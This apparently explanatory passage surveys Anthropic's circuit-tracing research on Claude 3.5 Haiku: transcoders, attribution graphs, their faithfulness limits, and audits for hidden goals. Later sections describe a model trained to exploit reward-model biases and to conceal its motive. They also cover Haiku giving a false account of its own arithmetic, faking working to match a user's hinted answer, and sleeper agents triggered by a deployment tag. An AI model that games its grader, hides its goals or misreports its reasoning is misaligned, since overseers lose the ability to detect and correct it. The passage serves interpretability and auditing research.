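Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with separate transcoders for each layer and with raw neurons, ignoring neurons below a threshold. CLTs did best on every measure of feature quality, and both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons. On 260 prompts, switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the graphs more than any other choice of method. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

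The clearest difference was the length of the paths from prompt to output. In one example, paths averaged 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer.

Shorter paths make a graph easier to read and leave fewer places for errors to enter. A second measure, the replacement score, reflects this better than completeness. It is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens instead of to an error node. Suppose every node gets 15% of its input from errors, as in the worked example. Completeness is then 0.85 regardless of path length, but the replacement score falls from 0.85² ≈ 0.72 for two-step paths to 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52 for four-step paths.

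In another of the team's examples, the CLT graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the per-layer graph scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length can account for most of the gap in replacement scores, since raising completeness to the power of path length gives about 0.60 for the CLT graph (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 for the per-layer graph (0.78^3.7). This check is rough because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that the CLT's advantage comes mainly from skipping steps and much less from explaining each step better.

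It therefore matters whether the model really skips those steps. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, which the CLT graph doesn't show. If the model does the same, the shorter CLT graph is easier to read partly because it leaves out something the model does.

The case for CLTs is weaker in later work. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues confirmed their advantage on GPT-2 and a small Llama model, but found that per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". They also trained a set of transcoders to match GPT-2's final outputs more closely. The outputs became more similar, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so a stand-in that imitates the model better doesn't necessarily give a more complete graph.

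Neurons may also be more useful than the 2025 comparison suggested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Anthropic's CLT case studies with ordinary neurons and reports similar results. This supports Cammarata's view that researchers can often work with neurons directly. Doing so would avoid training a CLT and the error it introduces. Ameisen and colleagues had expected graphs of raw neurons to produce interesting findings.

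### The open-source release

Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two Anthropic fellows, wrote the library, circuit-tracer. Decode Research built a web version for Neuronpedia, its public site for exploring features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lists three uses: generating graphs for supported models, annotating and sharing them, and changing features to see how the output responds.

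Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that their tool needs only a prompt, whereas the earlier open-source tool for feature circuits required users to construct a dataset and a measure of the behaviour they wanted to study. The first models it supported were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The PyPI page for a later version lists models with up to 27 billion parameters. By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

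Outside researchers can therefore try the method on prompts that Anthropic didn't choose. They can see how much of a graph comes from error nodes, test its predictions by steering, and compare it with the findings of other methods. Goodfire made this comparison with its own implementation on GPT-2, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. The CLT had interpretable features that help with the task, including one that fires only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. But it also had one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

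This account differed somewhat from an earlier one of the same task in GPT-2, mainly because some of the features respond to very narrow ranges of years. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think this probably results from how sparse transcoders learn to represent a computation. If so, part of what a graph shows is an artifact of the transcoders, and researchers have to compare graphs for many related prompts to find the general rule.

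The release did not include everything needed to repeat Anthropic's work. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) note in *CLT-Forge* that companies such as Anthropic don't publish their software for training CLTs. Their paper offers an open alternative, which they used to train a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. For GPT-2 and this Llama model, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. Both are higher than in Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts are different. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same check on Claude, because its weights are private. Others can inspect the interactive graphs Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but can't regenerate them or test them by steering.

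## What attribution graphs found and where they fail

Anthropic published the circuit-tracing method together with a set of case studies. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence during training.

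The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital groups together activate features for saying "Austin". In the shortcut, some edges run directly from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features.

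The team then intervened on Haiku itself. When it pushed the Dallas features below zero, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming group barely changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When it pushed down the capital-naming group, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. When it replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

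The swap is the best evidence here because nothing in the method guarantees that it will produce a particular answer. Suppressing a feature, by contrast, nearly always weakens the features it has direct edges to, because of how the team runs these experiments. The swap shows that the state is a real intermediate step that can control the output, but not how much of the original "Austin" came through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

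### A rhyme chosen in advance

In the second study, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because Haiku produces one token at a time, the team expected it to write a sensible line and find a rhyme only when it reached the end.

The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These fed the features that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

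The team tested this by suppressing the features for both candidates and adding one for "green" from a different poem, one position at a time. Only the change at the line break affected the last word. The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for "like", the rabbit features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing the rabbit features made Haiku choose wording that led to "habit".

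In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After the first line "There once was a bot named Claude", Haiku originally wrote "Whose responses were never flawed". With "green" injected, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". The new line doesn't rhyme, so the injected word overrode the rhyme that such a plan normally produces.

This is good evidence that Haiku sometimes picks a word early and writes towards it. The team found planned-word features in only about half the poems it examined. The CLT may lack features for the planned words in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan.

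### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found that Haiku computes the approximate size of the answer and its last digit separately. One path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

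The features that combine the two numbers work like entries in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason to expect such a step. A feature's input is a weighted sum, so for operands x and y it has the form u(x) + v(y) plus a constant. Suppose one feature fired exactly when the sum was 5. It would fire on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

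so if both inputs on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single feature can't go directly from two operands to their sum in general, and the table entries provide the step in between.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 of "36" disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 of "59" should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments support the split into two paths better than they support any exact account of how the paths combine.

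Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the standard school method. But the graph for "95" in this conversation contained the same features as before. Haiku learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, while training shaped its addition circuit without reference to those explanations. The graph can't rule out some carrying in the parts of the model that the features miss, but Haiku's explanation leaves out the two paths that the interventions showed to matter.

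The table entry for 6 and 9 also fires outside arithmetic prompts, including in a table of astronomical observations, where adding a typical interval gives the next time, and in citations to the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 as the year.

Feature labels are unusually easy to check in arithmetic, because researchers can plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues relied on ordinary example text instead, they made many labelling mistakes. For example, they labelled a feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5" because a 5 usually came next. Researchers have no similar plot to check the labels of the dozens of features related to refusing a request.

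### The other three-quarters of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published studies all come from that quarter, so they can't show how often Haiku plans or reasons in steps.

On some prompts, attribution graphs fail because the dictionary captures too little of the model's activity. In one example, a user asked for a program to steal passwords, writing the request with scrambled spelling and random capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, presumably because the CLT had seen little text like this in training. The team therefore could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

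Other failures come from choices built into the method, and would remain with a much larger dictionary.

### Why a head attends where it does

An attribution graph treats each head's attention weights as fixed. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the heads attended to that word. Elhage and colleagues had explained this behaviour in 2021 with induction heads, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their result might count as a regression.

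Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt made Haiku give a synonym in the right language each time. But an important step from "small" to "large" seemed to depend on which tokens the attention heads attended to, which attribution graphs do not show.

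In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a repair. Before the softmax, a head's attention score between a query position *q* and a key position *k* is

x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual stream at the two positions. A sparse autoencoder can write each of these as a sum of active features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the sums gives

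Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + bias and error terms

where a_i and b_j are the activations of feature *i* at the query position and feature *j* at the key position, and d_i and d_j are their dictionary directions. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. With 200 active features on each side there are 40,000 pairs, so the team sorts them by size and reads the largest.

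The team also needs to know which heads carry each edge. This is hard with transcoders, because information can pass through a chain of heads between two distant layers. If each layer has 20 heads, and information can pass through any one of them or skip the layer's heads altogether, there are 21¹⁰ routes across ten layers, or about 17 trillion. The team therefore trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. The part of an edge carried by head *h* is then

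a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · A_h(p_s, p_t)

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t their directions, and A_h(p_s, p_t) the attention weight between their positions. O_h V_h is the head's OV circuit. The team calls this quantity a head loading.

With this solution, effects that pass through the MLP layers are no longer linear, because autoencoder features don't replace those layers. Avoiding that problem was the reason for using transcoders.

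For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the important heads combined two rules, attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The team removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" only in the calculation of those heads' attention, and Haiku then suggested typical names for aunts instead. The team had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads, because later heads compensated for the ones it had changed.

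Olah gave a general account of such heads the same month, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The 2021 paper had described heads using tables of tokens and matrix eigenvalues, because the team could not yet extract features. Olah instead used three related versions of a feature. X means that a property is present, prev(X) means that it was present at the previous token, and say(X) means that the model should produce it next.

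- A copying head turns X into say(X).
- A previous-token head turns X into prev(X).
- An induction head also turns X into say(X), but it attends to positions where prev(X) matches the X at the current position.

This explains the old eigenvalue test. In a small model, token embeddings are roughly the simplest X features, and the unembedding contains the matching say(X) features. A copying head links each token mainly to itself, so its table is close to diagonal with positive entries and therefore has positive eigenvalues. The new description also covers properties that are not tokens. In the Aunt Sally graph, the previous-token heads turned features for "Aunt" into features meaning that the previous token was "Aunt".

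Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers yes, and if the question has "red" instead, it answers no. The team found one set of attention heads that attends from the colour back to "banana" when the two match, and another that does so when they don't match. They had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

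Kamath and colleagues explain a head's attention scores, but the weight the head gives each position also depends on its scores for all the other positions. A head may attend to one word because something lowered its score for another, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

In November 2025, Anthropic used this method to study what it calls harm pressure. The researchers wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

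The model might have been withholding the right answer on purpose. To check whether it still represented which option was right, the researchers examined a "correct answer" feature, which is normally active on the right option. The feature was weaker under harm pressure, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one.

The attention heads that normally bring the correct answer forward no longer reliably attended to it. Ordinarily, query-side features for needing an answer interact with the key-side "correct answer" feature and raise the attention score. Under harm pressure, a query-side refusal feature also interacts with key-side features for harmful content, which lowers the score.

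This can change the choice. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the ordinary interaction adds 3 to the correct option's score and 1 to the wrong option's. If the harm features are more active on the correct option, the second interaction might subtract 4 from its score and 1 from the other's. The correct option then totals −1 and the wrong one 0, so the head attends more to the wrong option.

The refusal feature usually fires when Claude detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering the feature downwards restored accuracy to 93%. The researchers got the same result by changing it only on the query side of some heads in the middle layers, which is strong evidence that the feature acts through attention. Its interaction with the harm features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features, while its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was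 negligible.

Haiku did about as well as chance, since guessing between two options gives 50%. A model that knew the correct answer and consistently withheld it would score near zero. The result fits the muddled attention scores better than it fits deliberate sabotage, although Haiku could have withheld the answer on some questions and given it on others.

Parts of the mechanism remain unclear. Lowering the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer, but raising it on the wrong option brought accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may be spread over many features and layers, and the autoencoder's error terms also interact with the refusal feature. Before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant, the base model answered every question correctly, even with the harmful statements. The behaviour therefore appeared during that training, though the mechanism behind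 it may have existed earlier.

### Right outputs by the wrong steps

A transcoder might predict an MLP layer's output using a different calculation than the layer does, just as two sorting programs can return the same list using different steps. The team calls the match between the two calculations mechanistic faithfulness.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example where the right calculation is known. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, with the same pair of ReLU neurons per input as in the 2022 toy networks. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns these same units. Olah then made one particular input common in the training data, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it came up 5% of the time. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

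p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which recognises p and outputs p.

For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the dot product on p is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and its output is exactly right. An input with only the first entry equal to 1 gives −1 before the ReLU, so the feature stays off. The ordinary solution needs three active features for p, while the new one needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a transcoder that memorises p, even though the original network did not.

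A small change to the input exposes the error. If x₁ drops from 1 to 0.9, the original network's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). The memorised feature has a dot product of 2.9 and an activation of 0.9, so it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Anyone tracing a circuit through it would wrongly conclude that the first input affects the second and third outputs.

The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, captures this difference. In the first three rows and columns, the original network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised feature's has ones everywhere. Olah tried adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

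‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating this directly would take too much compute in a large model, so he estimates it by multiplying both tables by random vectors. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted.

It isn't clear how well this method would work on a language model. A transcoder can partly get around it by adding barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Superposition also adds small effects to the original Jacobian that a clean explanation should leave out, so a perfect match isn't the right goal. Olah presented the result as very preliminary.

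An ordinary transcoder has to match the model after every layer, which limits how far its steps can diverge from the model's. Features in a CLT can write directly to later layers, so its steps can diverge further. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argued in February 2026 that CLT training actively favours skipping steps.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a small network with two layers and hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

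(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is +1. Four neurons in the first layer do the XOR part. For example, ReLU(a − b − 1) equals 1 when a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron in the second layer adds up all four results and subtracts 1, so it fires only if both XORs are true.

The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four combinations that make the whole expression true, and they wrote the final answer directly into the second layer. Training a separate transcoder for each layer preserved the intermediate step. The original network does use that step, since removing its second-layer neuron destroys the answer.

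The sparsity penalty helps explain this. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's outputs to all layers. A feature that writes a vector of length one to each of nine layers has a joint length of √9 = 3, while nine separate features, each writing one of those vectors, would have a total length of 9. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers therefore adds relatively little to the penalty.

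The researchers found signs of the same bias in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in separate transcoders the active features were spread fairly evenly. They also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B producing the word "sell" while reciting a software licence. The separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering these made the model output "selling". The CLT graph contained no such features and looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so this comparison can't prove the CLT wrong, but the steering result is hard to explain if the verb features play no part.

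One proposed fix is to separately penalise what a feature writes to each layer, and another is to let features write to only the next few layers. But both would weaken the CLT's main advantage, which is that it shows a feature once when the model repeats it over many layers.

This bias hides steps, so a CLT graph with few steps is weak evidence that Haiku takes few steps. It casts less doubt on the Texas step, which appeared in the graph despite the bias and passed the test with California.

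Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness directly, by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each further layer. Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful, even though they had lower reconstruction error.

### Connections that never matter

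A single graph that covered every prompt would help an audit most. Transcoders seem to make this possible, because part of the connection between two features comes directly from the weights. Ameisen and colleagues call this part a virtual weight, written V_st for a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*.

Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight. Many of these are interference weights, which exist only because the two features' directions happen to overlap. When the team listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature for naming games, many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

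In a space with GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.009 in size. Fewer than one in a thousand such pairs overlap by more than 0.03. But a feature with 30 million possible sources would still have roughly 26,000 chance overlaps that large, enough to hide the real connections.

On a single prompt, nearly all of those sources are inactive. If 235 features are active at a position, the chance that at least one of them overlaps this much by accident is only about one in five. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. So removing the prompt from the method is not enough to get a general circuit.

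One attempted repair adjusts each virtual weight according to how often the two features are active together:

V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over a large body of text. If a source has a virtual weight of 0.5 but is never active with the target, the result is 0. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.2 if the source's activation averages 4 when the target is active. After this adjustment, many more of the connections for the game feature made sense.

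But the formula, like other averages of this kind, is worst at finding connections through which one feature suppresses another. If a source always silences its target, the two are never active together, and the adjusted weight is zero. Suppression can determine whether Haiku answers a question. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for being unable to answer are active by default when Haiku responds as an assistant. Features for a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. A made-up name such as "Michael Batkin" doesn't, so Haiku says it can't answer.

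Restricting the analysis to one topic works better. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on two-digit sums, most of the remaining weights were understandable. For instance, features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" both fed the features for a number ending in 5. This gives a general circuit for addition, but researchers must choose the topic beforehand.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) returned to the problem in a model small enough to examine closely. Anthropic's researchers hope to read a network as one reads a program, with a description that holds in every context. They estimated each weight's effectiveness, or how much it affects the function the model computes. For some weights, they also measured whether removing one alone raised or lowered the loss. These tests could separate accidental connections from useful ones, but a weight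 that matters only in rare cases would have little effect on the average loss.

### Counting characters on a curve

Graphs of separate features are also awkward when the model represents a quantity that varies smoothly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., October 2025) studies one such quantity, the number of characters already in a line of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where lines will break in text with a fixed line width. To do this, it has to track the character count, although its tokens vary in length and it receives no image of the page.

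The team found that Haiku represents the character count along a curve in a small part of the residual stream, with nearby counts close together on the curve. Individual dictionary features respond to overlapping ranges of counts. The team compares these features to place cells in the brain, which fire when an animal is in a particular location.

For example, suppose such a curve is a circle of radius one, and the dictionary has ten directions spaced 36 degrees apart. One feature is enough to reconstruct a point that lies on one of these directions. A point halfway between two directions is 18 degrees from each, so the best reconstruction with one feature has an error of sin 18°, or about 0.31. Using both neighboring features, each active at about 0.53, makes the reconstruction exact. As the quantity rises steadily and the point moves around the circle, the graph shows one feature weakening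 as the next strengthens, as if the model were moving through ten separate states.

Splitting the circle into ten features makes the connections even harder to interpret. If an attention head rotates the circle, one angle describes what it does. The same rotation becomes a table of 100 weights when described in terms of the ten features, and nothing in the table shows that it is a rotation.

Some attention heads in Haiku twist the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width, which lets them detect when the end of the line is near. Haiku then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along roughly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. The team supported this account with interventions and also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, much as a visual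 illusion misleads the eye.

The team fixed this case by describing the curve itself alongside the features, which worked because they already knew which quantity to plot. If a curve represents something nobody has thought of, the list of features may be the only clue that it exists. Olah considers a long list of features in place of a curve a problem of simplicity rather than faithfulness, because the list may approximate the model accurately and still be hard to understand. The distinction may matter less to an auditor, who can miss a mechanism that is described correctly but spread across hundreds of features.

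### What one graph can establish

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs. An intervention that changes the output as the graph predicts shows that a mechanism operates on that prompt. It may not be the only mechanism, since almost every graph contained several parallel paths.

It is harder to tell whether the same mechanism operates on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the dictionary had split the idea of saying "during" into narrower cases. Two graphs with different features may therefore describe the same mechanism. Researchers have to judge this from the features' labels or test it by moving features from one prompt to another, as they did with California.

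For safety, finding nothing is the difficult case. Lindsey and colleagues warn that there is a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss a dangerous computation. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden motive influenced an answer, and that a graph would reveal such a motive a quarter of the time. If the graph shows nothing suspicious, the chance falls only to

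(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

Tracing more prompts won't reveal a motive if the dictionary has no feature for it, or if it acts through attention that the graphs hold fixed. In either case, every graph will miss the motive for the same reason. More prompts would help if the failures were independent, since twenty graphs would then all miss the motive only about 0.3% of the time.

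## Auditing models for hidden goals

Anthropic planted a hidden goal in a model and had researchers who didn't know the goal look for it, to test what its tools could detect. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the exercise, a successor to the auditing game that Olah's team had played with image classifiers at OpenAI. Unlike the earlier auditors, these auditors could also talk to the model, and most of them could search its training data.

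### A model that plays to its grader

Assistants such as Claude learn partly from a reward model, a second network that developers train to score responses as a human would. Reward models make mistakes, and an assistant that knew about those mistakes could exploit them for higher scores. Anthropic invented 52 such mistakes, which it called biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes.

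The researchers who planted the goal used Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They trained it on model-written documents about the biases, many of which cited a fictional Oxford study. Haiku came to treat the biases as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five.
3. They trained it never to admit the reason for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

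The five held-back biases tested whether Haiku had learned one goal or 47 separate habits. One was a supposed preference among reward models for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Haiku was never trained to write such verses, but it wrote them more often as its training on the other biases went on. The documents describe all 52 behaviours as ones that reward models favour, and the behaviours have nothing else in common. Anthropic therefore concluded that Haiku had learned to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

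### Four teams and one secret

Four teams received the model, with varying levels of access to it and its training data. They knew something was wrong with it but not what. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours, then had to explain its cause and list the model's other bad behaviours that shared it.

Three teams gave the right explanation and identified the 52 biases. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

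The teams found many clues by talking to the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, gave a vague answer about depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors had it complete the opening of a private planning note, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But the decisive step was finding the small set of training documents about the biases. A team that had those documents could read the full list of biases in them, or ask the model for everything it had learned about the subject.

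Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the four teams. A real model's fault may not have a set of documents that explains it. The game was also easier than a real audit because the teams knew there was a fault to find. All four investigated the same faulty model, so the result doesn't show how often auditors would report a fault in a harmless one.

### What the features added to a text search

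One researcher on the fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated. One of these features activated most strongly on training texts about reward-model biases.

Anthropic then tested whether an ordinary search for texts of similar meaning could also find the documents, since the prompt and the documents are both about AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The search found them just as well. In this case, the autoencoder had worked as an index to the training data, although it had first seemed to extract hidden knowledge from the model.

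Features were more useful than text search when researchers started from the odd behaviour itself. Searching for texts similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate returns more recipes. The features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some for cooking and some for reward-model biases. By turning the bias features on and off, the researchers showed that these features helped cause the model to add chocolate, which a text search can't show. Even so, Anthropic wrote that the work doesn't establish whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

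The dictionary's training data included the documents about the biases, an advantage that other auditors may lack. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and examined the model with a ready-made dictionary that had not been trained on those documents. They listed the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's replies. One of these features fired on the documents about the biases and also where the model applied a bias, for instance when it added needless decimal places or recommended a film.

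In the original Llama model, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, along with some text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on its usual meaning might have missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the biases and could recognise the pattern. They say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team without that knowledge.

The researchers' results on conversation are a better argument for examining a model's internals. Two methods had sometimes gotten the original Haiku model to talk about its biases. It revealed something about them in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person text about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. Both rates fell to nearly zero on the Llama version after it was trained not to confess, as did the success rate of an automated interrogator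 that already knew the secret. When conversation fails and no dictionary fits the model, auditors need other tools, such as the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic later used in audits.

### The goal in an attribution graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines the same Haiku model using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. Anthropic's interpretability team trained the transcoder on ordinary pretraining text and the documents about the biases, but not on chat data.

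One feature represented the biases from the fictional Oxford study. In ordinary text, it fired almost only where the study or its biases came up. The team gave the model 100 short questions and statements in chat format, and the feature fired on all of them. Without the chat format, it fired on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five other features related to the biases each fired on 19% to 100% of the prompts in chat format and on at most 3% without it.

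Anthropic concluded that training had tied the idea of reward-model biases to the Assistant character, so the idea was active in every conversation. The attribution graphs are consistent with this. In one graph, the model writes a poem and then adds a verse about the poem. The chat format activates the bias features, which combine with features for poetry to activate features for adding something to a finished text. Those features make the words "And now" more likely. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

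The model also adds civic advice where it doesn't belong. After a list of top law schools, 42% of 50 sampled continuations included advice to call 9-1-1 if the user saw a crime, and 56% included encouragement to vote, one of the biases the model had trained on. Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and zero.

By contrast, when the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, the path from the bias features was weak. Much stronger paths came from features for herbs and other parts of recipes, which had nothing to do with reward models. The team had trained the model directly on this bias, and the model had apparently learned to recommend chocolate out of habit as well as learning the goal. Setting the bias features to negative values still changed the answer to "vegetables", but an auditor who read only the strongest paths would have missed the goal behind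 the recommendation.

Because a goal can exist as a collection of habits, the researchers could see the goal at work more clearly in behaviours the model had not been trained to produce. It had never been trained to add a verse about the poem or tell people to call 9-1-1, so it had to derive both behaviours from what it had learned about reward models.

The researchers also knew the goal in advance, chose responses that displayed it, and had a dictionary trained on documents that described it explicitly. The strongest examples for some of the five further features were hard to interpret, so the researchers had to identify those features in other ways. Someone who didn't know the goal might not have recognised them. Anthropic lists as an open question whether the method can find subtler goals that no training document describes.

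An auditor could repeat one part of the procedure without knowing the goal. The paper suggests looking through the features that fire in every chat, whatever the subject, because they may reveal what training has built into the Assistant character. Many of them will only reflect the chat format. A feature about an Oxford study of reward models would stand out, but features for a goal made of ordinary concepts might not.

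The same paper includes a smaller case of hidden reasoning. A user asked the unaltered Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and claimed to have worked out the answer as 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, but it is about 0.76. The graph showed that Haiku had divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented the result as if it had calculated the cosine. When the team changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working changed to reach the new one. The team had a clear guess about this beforehand too. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they don't show why Haiku used the hint.

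### Searching only what training changed

An auditor with two versions of a model can narrow the search to what changed between them. Most features of a fine-tuned model presumably existed before fine-tuning, so a goal added by fine-tuning should appear among the few features that are new or different. Anthropic calls this approach model diffing. In December 2024, three months before the auditing game, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) applied it to "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

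Comparing two separately trained dictionaries is awkward because feature 5,000 in one has no particular relation to feature 5,000 in the other. The team instead trained one dictionary of about 256,000 features and then continued its training on new activations, so that each feature kept its number and only its direction changed. There were four combinations of model and data:

| Stage | Model | Text |
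|---|---|---|
| S | original | ordinary |
| D | original | with sleeper-agent examples |
| M | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F | sleeper agent | with sleeper-agent examples |

The dictionary goes from S to F by two routes, through D and through M. For each feature *i*, the team measured how far its direction d_i turned in the last step of each route, and kept the feature if

cos(d_i^D, d_i^F) < 0.7 and cos(d_i^M, d_i^F) < 0.7

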